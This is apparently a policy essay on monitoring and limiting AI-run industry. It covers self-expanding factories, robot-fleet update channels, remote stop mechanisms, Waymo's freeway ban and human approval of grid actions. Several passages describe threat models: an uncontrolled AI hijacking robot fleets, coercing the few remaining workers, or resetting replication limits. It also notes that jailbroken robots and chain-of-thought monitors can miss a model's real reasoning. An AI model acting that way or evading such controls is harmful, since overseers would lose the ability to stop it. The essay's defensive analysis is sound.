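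Counting robots could miss a factory that can expand by itself, because such a factory might contain few of them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular manufacturing, argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that people seldom call the machines that move things in factories "robots", and that most of these machines are simpler, more specialised and often faster than robots. He compares two ways of making a product that takes 1,000 motions. One uses 1,000 general-purpose robots working in parallel. The other passes the product along a chain of 1,000 devices that each make a single motion and would not count as robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

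Drexler expects the decisive change to come when AI designs the production machines, since design is now a costly bottleneck and computer-controlled tools can already make many of the parts. He sees a role for humanoid robots in odd jobs that require improvisation, but considers those jobs unimportant because they are infrequent. That is a good argument about output, but infrequent jobs can be decisive for self-sufficiency, because a single failed transformer that no machine can replace might shut down a chip plant. A robot count may therefore indicate something about repair and mining but miss most of manufacturing.

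### How near is self-sufficiency?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee gave very different answers. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason was the robots' bodies. Human hands have far better touch and control than robots' hands, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is commercially useless. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Six years earlier, he had written about delivery robots from the company Starship, which seemed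 about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they still hadn't done so.

Cotra thought the robots' software was the bigger obstacle. Companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so many bodies might be ready to use when better AI arrived. If the bodies were good enough and production doubled every year, she would extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production grows, but said that nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough.

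They also disagreed about the last few tasks to automate. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of a job while a person does the rest. The remaining work is scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person needs one on site. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, after specialised programs could already do arithmetic and play chess.

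Lee also objects that factories depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this work because it is so profitable, and that future systems might learn the rest by trial and error.

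Lee's example is weaker than it looks because its specialists vanish overnight, whereas in Cotra's forecast they spend years working beside the systems that are learning their jobs. The example does show that chip-making could take longer to automate than tasks anyone can learn from a manual.

Cotra and Lee would both change their minds on evidence from the next few years. Cotra would plot the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots made each year, and would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants to know how much of the physical work machines already do at power plants and at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Lee would watch the number and abilities of humanoid robots, and especially their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still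 essential. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work.

She also suggested tracking the number of people AI production cannot do without, which works better as a tripwire than any of these measures. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, and would watch for it to fall to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once only thousands or hundreds are left, an AI might need to coerce or recruit very few people. The number would fall long before adequacy, and inspectors could estimate it from staffing records and lists of tasks without stopping production. Suppose a government wanted to keep it above 10,000. If the number halved every year and the government needed two years to respond, the tripwire would have to be set at 40,000.

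Nobody has yet made the map of tasks that this count requires. Coefficient Giving, which offered funding for such research in 2026, found almost no work that applied robotics research to the question of self-sufficiency. The count would also miss the other route that Cotra takes seriously, in which superintelligent systems develop microscopic self-copying machines. Lee thinks developing them could take decades.

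### Bans and licences

Like the examples published alongside the Global Call for AI Red Lines, two other prominent lists leave out self-expanding factories, so none of the three sets a numerical limit on them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a December 2025 meeting where 76 experts discussed seven areas of risk. Its closest proposal would limit or prohibit autonomous control by AI in safety-critical fields such as energy, water and finance. For rapid increases in AI capability, the report suggests thresholds that are "yet to be defined", and it records the objection that any line through a continuous process would be arbitrary. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) covers AI systems that copy themselves or create new AI systems of similar ability, but not robot factories that build more robot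 factories.

The narrowest limit a government could add is a ban on making hazardous goods, such as toxins or explosives, from order to finished product without a person's approval. Coefficient Giving gives a reason to start there, since an AI that could run biological laboratories by itself might cause a catastrophe without anything like a robot army. A single unapproved batch would cross the threshold and close the production line. Manufacturers would record who approved each batch, and inspectors would compare those records with deliveries of ingredients.

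A manufacturer could get around the ban by dividing the work between plants so that none made the whole product, so the rule would have to track the ingredients. It could also pay someone to approve every batch without checking it. The Future Society reports the same worry about weapons, where outsiders can hardly tell whether a person made a real decision or approved automatically. Production could move abroad, although customs officers could check imports of these goods for approval records. Because the ban covers few products, its economic cost would be small, but it would not restrict a network of mines and factories that multiplied without making anything hazardous.

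A licence for self-expanding plants would cover that network. Owners would need permission to use a production system's output to enlarge the system once human labour fell below a set level, for example 1,000 hours for every million dollars of new machinery. That number is only an illustration, and regulators would need tests like those described above to choose a real one. They might have time to learn from small plants first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a relatively gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

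The obvious way to evade the licence is to split the process across several companies. One makes machine tools, another makes robots and a third runs mines, so that none of them reproduces itself. The licence would therefore have to cover the whole network, but every industrial economy is already a network that makes its own machines. Only the amount of human labour distinguishes a dangerous network from an ordinary one, and owners could inflate that amount by hiring people for unnecessary work.

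Relocation is a more serious problem for licences than for the ban. A country that allowed unlimited expansion could export cheap ordinary goods that look the same as anyone else's, and it would gain most if growth were as fast as supporters of the limit fear. Countries that enforced the licence would grow more slowly as a result.

Governments might also fail to agree on limits once the factories exist. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which private robot fleets can sustain their own production by 2029. Political parties split over whether to support the robotics companies or the military establishment, and legislatures decide nothing. The scenario gives a plausible reason to pass a licensing law before there are powerful owners to oppose it.

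### Keeping one step in human hands

Older rules for self-replicating machines make the machines depend on something people supply. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, began drafting guidelines at a California workshop in 1999, when people feared that microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, list the main rules. Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and they should leave audit trails. Designers should build in safety mechanisms, such as an expiry date or complete dependence on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. They could also transmit the building instructions from outside, so that the machines cannot copy themselves once the transmission stops.

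The 2006 version of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the means to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A machine that needs instructions sent to it is therefore not an autonomous replicator. FANUC's factory isn't one either, because it lacks much of what it needs to build another factory.

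Engineers have suggested similar controls for self-replicating machines in space. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes making machines on the Moon dependent on scarce materials, which would serve as a kill switch. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes limiting how many times they can replicate, modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. If every machine copies itself once per cycle, a limit of ten cycles would allow one machine to become 1,024, and a limit of twenty would allow about a million. But an AI that could rewrite the machines' software might reset the counter.

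No government has enforced the Foresight rules. Companies were to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of possible safety standards, including standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

Jacobstein acknowledged that even a 99.99% effective ban could leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Rules that were too strict could also drive research underground and put law-abiding countries at an economic and military disadvantage. He noted that nuclear controls have partly worked because the raw materials are hard to get, whereas advanced nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere.

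For AI-run industry, this suggests that people should keep control of a production step that is hard to reproduce. Steel-making and routine repairs would be poor choices, since any country could automate them. Advanced chips are a better candidate, because few organisations can make them and, if Lee is right, much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. A government could require that only people carry out certain steps in chip production, and could halt chip deliveries to any network expanding without a licence.

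An AI-run network that stockpiled five years' supply of chips could run for five years after a cut-off, so the rule would also need to limit stocks. The reserved step would protect people only as long as machines could not learn it, and inspectors would have to check regularly whether they could. A country that feared losing access to chips would also have a strong reason to build its own factories without the restriction.

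The cost of reserving some chip factory work for people depends on how much automating it would gain. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would bring large gains beyond the savings on salaries, in which case the rule would cost little. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC can build, and expects automation to be a way to expand faster. If so, requiring a human step could limit the whole supply of chips. The rule would then be most expensive once AI could finally do without people, which is also when companies would have the strongest reason to lobby against it.

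## Reporting and restricting robot fleets

Limits on factories would not affect the robots that already work in warehouses, on streets and in homes. In RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that a single software update could turn millions of them hostile. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots, and they consider hostile control by a state, a criminal group or an AI that people no longer control.

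There is already some evidence of shared weaknesses. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that commercial robots run by language models can be jailbroken, meaning that someone can word an instruction to get around the safety rules. The rest of RAND's scenario lies in the future. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and robots with high mobility, capable hands and enough onboard computing to run such an AI. RAND gives no probability for this, and points out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

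RAND arranges the defences as a three-layer pyramid. The base is safe design. A robot that breaks down should move somewhere harmless, such as the side of the road, and people should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous job. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, which includes liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and outright bans.

The law's strictness should depend on what a robot can do and where it works. Vermeer and colleagues would allow a vacuuming robot in homes and offices with hardly any rules, regulate it more closely on a military base, and ban it from a military command centre, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved. They would ban civilian sales of armed, general-purpose robots everywhere. For everything else, they borrow a principle from computer security, under which a robot gets only the hardware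 and software its job requires and the maker must justify any extras. None of these red lines and design rules has a numerical threshold.

### What RAND's sample rules would block

The RAND paper lists nine sample policies. One would ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots, cars and drones. These machines would instead use narrow AI trained for navigation and their specific task, so a hijacked robot could follow harmful instructions but could not devise its own harmful plan. A related rule would stop an AGI from writing or downloading a robot's control software unless a person authorised and supervised the process.

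Both rules depend on a definition of AGI that an inspector could apply, and robot makers are making AGI harder to distinguish from narrower AI. Perlo and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements, and think these could bring sharp jumps in what robots can do. An inspector would have to decide how many different tasks such a model must be able to perform to count as general.

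Another rule would allow software updates only when a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop someone nearby from reprogramming a robot by radio while it works, and would keep a faulty update from taking effect during a job. It would not stop a malicious update from the maker's own servers, which could reach the whole fleet by morning if the robots charged every night. Sending each update to only 1% of the fleet for the first week would limit the damage, but would also delay urgent security fixes, and malicious code could lie dormant until the week was over.

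RAND would also require robots to have receivers for geofence signals, which mark areas they must stay out of. A transmitter at an oil refinery could turn back a drone that had strayed or whose owner was careless. The receiver would have to act directly on the motors to turn back a hijacked drone, because the hijacker could make the main software ignore the signal. The signals would also need a cryptographic signature, because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could use them to control where robots go.

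A status beacon would broadcast each robot's position and condition to people, other robots and authorised monitors nearby. It cannot stop a robot, and a hijacked robot could falsely report that it is working normally. The beacon's main value is that a robot without one would stand out.

RAND suggests limiting speed, range of motion and torque (turning force) for some uses, so that a robot caring for an elderly person could not grip hard enough to injure them. This may be the most robust of the sample rules. Limits that the maker builds into the motors and gears hold no matter who controls the software, whereas a hostile update can remove limits set only in software.

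Vermeer and colleagues have serious doubts about restrictions of this kind. They find few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, because the mobility and dexterity that would help an attacker also make a robot worth buying. A ban would require agreement that it was necessary, but in most cases the robots' expected benefits might outweigh their risks. Rogue builders could ignore the ban, and legitimate companies could follow its wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a maker could meet a cap on onboard computing by selling a robot with a small computer and an empty slot for a larger one. The researchers also expect that inspecting so many robots would be hard. They still want governments to start now, while designs and standards are easy to change.

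### The problem with a remote off switch

Some of RAND's proposed rules conflict. One would ban robots from receiving wireless signals, so that nobody could hijack them at work. Others would require wireless receivers so that authorised people could steer robots away from hazards or shut them down. RAND reconciles the rules with an exception for an encrypted channel reserved for authorised controllers. The fleet's security would then depend on the keys to that channel, because anyone who stole them would control the system the government intended as its last resort.

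If the channel can steer robots, the thief could use it to take them over, but if it carries only a stop command, the thief could at worst halt them. A mass halt would still be dangerous if cars stopped in tunnels or drones fell out of the sky. RAND therefore wants robots that are shutting down to avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go to a safe area and wait for repair. But a robot needs working navigation to do that, and nobody can trust the navigation on a hijacked robot. A designer has to choose between a crude stop that a hijacker cannot override and a controlled shutdown that a hijacker might be able to override.

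A reasonable compromise would be to build both a graceful shutdown and a crude one. The graceful shutdown would run on the robot's ordinary software and handle malfunctions. The crude one would be a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, for use when the software is under hostile control. Drones would need something gentler than a power cut, such as a parachute.

Dividing the keys would also help. Suppose five organisations each hold a key and any three must agree before robots stop. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three or more is about 1 in 100,000. The arrangement is also more reliable than a single key. If each organisation is unreachable 10% of the time, a single key holder would fail to respond in one emergency out of ten, but fewer than three of the five would be reachable less than 1%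 of the time. However, the failures may not be independent. If all five organisations stored their keys with the same software, one flaw could expose them all.

Robots could also run on a permission that expires, for example every 24 hours, unless an authorised body renews it. This resembles the proposals to make self-copying machines depend on something people supply. Unlike a stop command, an expiring permission would halt even a robot that had moved out of radio range, but anyone who blocked the renewals could also stop the fleet.

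### What a deployment report would contain

To place a tripwire on robot fleets, a regulator would need regular reports from the companies that make, operate and supply software for them. A useful report would have five entries:

- **Numbers.** How many robots are active, by country and software version.
- **Mobility and dexterity.** Whether the robots are fixed, roll, walk, drive or fly, how much they can lift, and what their hands can do.
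- **Onboard computing.** Whether a robot can run its AI model by itself or depends on a model in a data centre.
- **Update control.** Every organisation that can change how the robots behave.
- **Largest channel.** The greatest number of robots that a single organisation can reach, and their share of the fleet.

The entry on computing helps determine which response would work. Cutting the connection disables robots that depend on a distant data centre, but a robot with its own model can keep operating. RAND considers a robot less useful to an adversary if it lacks the hardware to run a large model, which is true once the connection is cut. Until then, a model in a data centre can direct thousands of robots that have very little computing power of their own.

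Update control has to cover more than the manufacturer, because the company that licenses the software, the operator of a rented fleet and the provider of the model in the data centre may each be able to change what the robots do.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Active robots | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Brands | Five, with 40,000 robots each | One |
| Who can send updates | One software supplier for four of the brands; the fifth brand for its own robots | Ten operators, each for its own 20,000 robots |
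| Largest channel | 160,000 robots | 20,000 robots |
| Share of the fleet | 80% | 10% |

A hostile update could reach eight times as many robots in Fleet A as in Fleet B, even though Fleet B looks more concentrated by brand because one company made all its robots. Fleet B would comply with a cap of 100,000 robots per channel, but Fleet A would not. If Fleet B's manufacturer had kept a recovery key that works on every robot, in case an operator loses its own, the fleet's largest channel would reach all 200,000 robots. The report therefore has to include an explicit question about recovery keys.

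The threshold should apply to the number of robots one channel can reach rather than its share of the total, because a channel that reaches all 500 robots in a fleet is less dangerous than one that reaches one million out of ten million. The share is useful for choosing a response. If one channel reaches most of the robots, splitting it up would reduce the risk without removing any.

Sales figures give a rough idea of how concentrated humanoid robots are. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026) reports that AgiBot shipped around 9,700 in the first half of 2026, over 43% of the world total, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000, or 31%. If each company signs the updates for its own robots, AgiBot's update channel reaches more than two fifths of the humanoids shipped in that period. Rental could concentrate control further. In *Global Humanoid Robot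 Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, the market research firm Counterpoint Research expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain leased robots. A platform that served several brands might be able to reach robots from all of them.

The five largest makers are all Chinese, so the keys would often be in a country where foreign regulators cannot carry out inspections. RAND regards Chinese dominance of robotics as a national security risk for the United States for related reasons. A regulator could require importers to hold the keys to the robots they sell, but it would then have to check that the manufacturer had not kept a copy.

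RAND's doubt about scale applies only partly to these reports. Inspectors can check a reported count by sampling. Suppose they find 1,000 robots at work in randomly chosen places and look each one up in the companies' records. If 900 appear, the records cover about 90% of robots, give or take two percentage points. Checking a count of ten million robots takes hardly any larger a sample than checking a count of 100,000. Software is also easier to inspect than the number of robots suggests, because thousands of machines run the same version. The doubt does hold for hidden robots, and sampling cannot rule out a back door in the software.

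### How many robots there are

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. The IFR counted more than 600,000 new installations that year, 59% of them in China, and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At 9% a year, the number of robots in operation would double in about eight years.

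Most of these machines would be of little use to a hijacker outside the factory. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines. It puts China's production of industrial robots at 556,000 in 2025. That is nearly as many as IFR counts as newly installed worldwide, so the two organizations probably define industrial robots differently. Mobile robots are fewer, but their numbers are growing faster. IFR (2026) also reported shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

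Humanoid robots come closest to the combination that RAND fears, and nobody has a reliable count of them. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots worldwide for the first half of 2026 and Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from IDC, another research firm. A tripwire set at 20,000 robots would have been triggered by every count except Smart Analytics Global's.

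The estimates of growth also differ. Counterpoint's total was nearly four times that of a year earlier, while IDC's was more than five times. This may be partly because the firms define "humanoid" differently, for instance in whether they include a machine with two arms and a head on a wheeled base. A law would have to define the term, but the definition would matter less because deployment reports would list the robots' capabilities.

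Humanoid robot shipments for 2026 had passed 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Adding the 16,000 installed in 2025 gives about 54,000 humanoids in 21 months, roughly 1% of the number of industrial robots.

Few humanoid robots do productive work so far. IDC (2026) reported in April that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5%. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

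The case for counting humanoids now rests on their growth. Counterpoint's figures imply that the total, excluding the few built before 2025, doubled about every five months in 2026. At that rate, and with a two-year response delay, the placement rule would put the line at about 4% of the dangerous level. Such growth is easier from a small base and may not last. IDC forecasts over 510,000 shipments in 2030, which implies that growth will slow considerably. To reach that number from the 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026, shipments would need to double only about every 15 months.

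### Registries that already exist

IFR's statistics are meant to describe a market. They show how many robots there are and roughly where, but not who can update the robots. IFR uses the international standard's definition of an industrial robot, a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes, so a machine counts whether or not it has a network connection.

The United States keeps closer track of civilian drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams. Hobbyists register once for all their drones, so there are fewer registrations than drones. A further rule, Remote ID, requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, and the position of the operator or the take-off point. Police near a drone can therefore find out whose it is. The FAA first proposed sending this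 information over the internet too, but dropped the idea from the final rule in 2021, and the broadcasts do not provide a live national count.

Remote ID is the closest existing equivalent of RAND's status beacon and has the same weakness, since someone with harmful intentions can switch the transmitter off. It also identifies the owner and operator, whereas a fleet tripwire depends on who writes the software.

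In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports allow investigators to spot a fault that recurs across a fleet. They do not include the number of cars on the road or the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. They also omit dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash.

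China has gone furthest in tracking humanoid robots. In June 2026, a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a national platform that gives each robot a 29-character identity code, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). The code records the robot's manufacturer, model, hardware and level of AI capability, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The platform also logs joint wear, battery status and the AI's training history.

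The accompanying standard covers a robot's whole life, according to Zhou (2026) in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. Companies must file a record of every humanoid sold or used in China. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the robot to its code and retest it. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be erased and its registrations cancelled. By 9 June the platform covered more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. Officials acknowledged that the next task was to turn the standard into industry practice.

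This scheme supplies the first three entries of a deployment report, at least in part. The committee designed it mainly to settle whether the user or the manufacturer is liable after an accident, and the rules Zhou describes do not require companies to declare who can send updates. Adding that field would be easy, since every robot already has a file. But a national platform with a live connection to every humanoid needs careful design. If it could send commands to the robots, rather than only receive their data as a register does, it would become the country's largest channel for controlling them.

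Perlo and colleagues conclude that existing American, European and British rules for industrial robots and automated vehicles are insufficient for robots that act with high autonomy and keep learning. A robot that learns after its safety test may behave differently from when it was tested. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, and warn against adding new laws without considering existing ones, since the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways.

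### How California took Waymo off the freeways

A regulator can restrict a fleet within days when the legal and technical means are in place, as California did in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, six days after the first incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The public learned of the change on 17 November.

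The DMV could move quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what most companies must do to get a permit. They must drive at least 50,000 test miles and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that covers cybersecurity as well as driving. They must also name the conditions in which the cars will drive themselves and certify that the cars cannot do so in any others. The company therefore already has the means to comply if the DMV removes freeways from its permit.

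The department also had evidence of a pattern. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. None of the incidents on 5 November would have appeared in crash reports, because nobody hit anything. California's permit rules are broader, requiring applicants to report certain braking events and any driverless cars that became immobilised on the road, as well as submit the collision reports they sent to NHTSA.

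Waymo could comply because it controls its cars centrally, and it had a strong reason to do so because it wanted its freeway permission back. It even paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The restriction was also narrow enough for Waymo to tolerate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and that Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

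The order was not strictly a tripwire, because no number set in advance triggered it. Instead, the DMV judged that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That discretion let the department act before anyone was hurt, and despite Waymo's figures, which show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. This is a good reason to report incidents by software version.

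The six days also make the system look somewhat better than it is. Waymo had gradually brought back freeway rides from late July, after corrective measures that turned out not to work. The second restriction came about half a year after the problem first appeared in the May incidents. A tripwire's condition for resuming matters as much as its condition for stopping. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the order, and has set no date.

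California can act even faster in emergencies. Under rules adopted in 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to direct its cars out of an area, or keep them from entering it, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to a DMV statement carried by Sierra Daily News. This has much the same effect as RAND's geofence, but the instruction goes to the company, so the cars need no extra receiver that someone might hijack.

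Humanoids in private homes would be harder to restrict in this way, because their makers sell them to thousands of separate owners and a regulator can only withdraw a permit if the law requires one. The easiest way to create that requirement would be to license the company that controls the robots' software updates, since it can still reach them after they are sold.

Both Californian powers work only if the company still controls its cars. If a hostile party had taken over Waymo's servers, the company's managers could not have carried out the DMV's order. Only a mechanism outside the company's systems, such as a separate stop circuit or a permission that expires, could then halt the fleet, and it would have to be installed in the robots before the takeover.

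## Limits on AI control of power grids and other critical infrastructure

California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways because passengers had other ways to travel, but nobody can shut down an electricity grid for a few weeks while investigators look for a fault. Regulators of critical infrastructure therefore have to decide in advance what an AI may do, and make sure people can still run the system without it.

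### Recommend but never execute

The strictest proposal is one of the red lines from the Athens Roundtable session of 4 December 2025, which led to The Future Society's report on unacceptable AI risks. The red line would let advanced AI recommend actions on critical infrastructure but never carry them out without a person. It would also keep AI from controlling large financial services or the data centres it runs on.

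The 76 experts came from 16 countries and included people from governments, universities, AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. They named risks they would never permit, then discussed whether it was possible to define, measure and enforce a limit on each. They spoke on condition of anonymity, and The Future Society derived the red lines from the transcripts. It describes them as ideas that gathered "notable support" without full consensus, which could mean support from a minority of the participants or from nearly all of them.

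The participants' main argument was that no developer can guarantee that a language model will resist every jailbreak, because people can word a request in endlessly many ways. If the model can open circuit breakers, anyone who jailbreaks it can open them too. That is a strong reason to keep language models away from the controls. The argument hardly applies to a small forecasting program that takes in only temperatures and past demand, although an attacker could still feed it false readings.

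The report recommends chain-of-thought monitoring, or checking the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, as a supporting measure. It also recommends a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a piece of software, so that a utility can see which AI models its suppliers have built into their equipment. The list is more dependable because an inspector can compare it with the equipment. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its decision, and many control programs produce no written reasoning at all.

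The participants also recorded the objection that adopting AI too slowly can do a country major economic and social harm, so some governments may hesitate to limit it strictly. Google's data centres illustrate the pressure to give AI more control. In 2016 Google's AI recommended cooling settings to the staff. By 2018 Google let it apply the settings directly, partly because the staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. The staff could still switch the AI off.

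### How much time a person has

Whether a person can approve an action depends on how quickly the grid needs it.

| Task | Time available | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a damaged line | Under a tenth of a second | No |
| Keeping the frequency steady | Seconds | No |
| Dispatch: telling power stations how much to produce | About five minutes | Only the schedule as a whole |
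| Planning maintenance and outages | Days to months | Yes |

Protection relays, which do the fastest job, measure the current in a line and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. On a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker typically need about five cycles of the alternating current, or 83 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a light, and by then the fault could have damaged equipment or spread.

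Frequency control is slower but still too fast for a person to approve each correction. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. Controllers on the turbines respond within seconds, and a central computer sends corrections to selected power stations every few seconds. At one correction every four seconds, an operator would have to approve 21,600 a day.

People can sometimes make a crucial decision within minutes. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that record cold in Texas in February 2021 pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, 12 more than a typical winter peak. Power stations failed in the cold, and on 15 February the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations would have disconnected automatically, and most of the state could have lost power. Operators ordered utilities to cut off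 customers and brought the frequency back above 59.4 hertz in under four and a half minutes. They could act that fast because they already had the authority and a prepared procedure. If a rule had required them to consult a manager first, they might have run out of time.

In ordinary dispatch, software works out the cheapest way to meet demand every five minutes or so. If it sends instructions to 500 generators, an operator approving them one by one would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The operator can realistically check the total, look at unusual changes and block a schedule that seems wrong. Grid planning is slow enough for people to review each decision separately.

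The Athens rule therefore works as written for planning but needs adapting for dispatch. For the two fastest tasks, people can only approve the method in advance, as engineers already do when they choose, test and sign off relay settings. American stock exchanges also rely on a rule approved in advance, which automatically halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It stopped trading four times in March 2020. Water supply is usually easier to supervise because tanks hold hours of reserves, which would give a person time to approve most valve movements.

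### Separating AI from older automation

A ban on all automatic action would outlaw protection relays and make blackouts more likely. The rule has to exempt automation utilities have relied on for decades, but some of that automation is already called AI. Kroposki, who works at a US national laboratory, points out that energy companies have used AI for decades and that only language models and other generative AI are new.

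CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the use of AI in computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine security agencies from seven countries published this guidance on 3 December 2025. It draws the most useful distinction, separating logic that engineers have written out, including the logic in some safety systems, from machine learning, language models and AI agents. It concentrates on the learned systems because they raise harder safety questions.

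This distinction leaves some difficult cases. According to CISA, some industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. PNNL, an American national laboratory, has a project called HADREC that applies deep reinforcement learning (a form of trial-and-error training) to emergency grid control. People could not approve each of such a system's actions, so a strict ban on learned AI would exclude it even if it prevented blackouts better than older methods.

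A regulator could instead require engineers to show in advance that the output of any system that acts without approval will stay within stated limits, whatever readings it receives. The system's behaviour must also not change unless they sign it off again. An ordinary relay meets both requirements. A small neural network with fixed weights might meet them if a separate device blocked any command outside the limits. A general-purpose agent that can write its own code would not meet them.

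The regulator would also have to cover indirect control. An AI that never opens a breaker itself could still determine when breakers open by rewriting the relays' settings every hour, so each new setting should count as an action that needs approval. CISA recommends adding points where a person can intervene whenever AI updates control logic, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

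A simpler test is where the AI sits in the network. Engineers commonly divide industrial networks into six levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA reports that companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. A regulator could set a tripwire that triggers when a language model is first able to send commands below level 4. An inspector could check this by examining the network connections. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network to the AI with no permanent route back in. The AI's output then cannot affect the control network unless someone adds a connection or carries it across.

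### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

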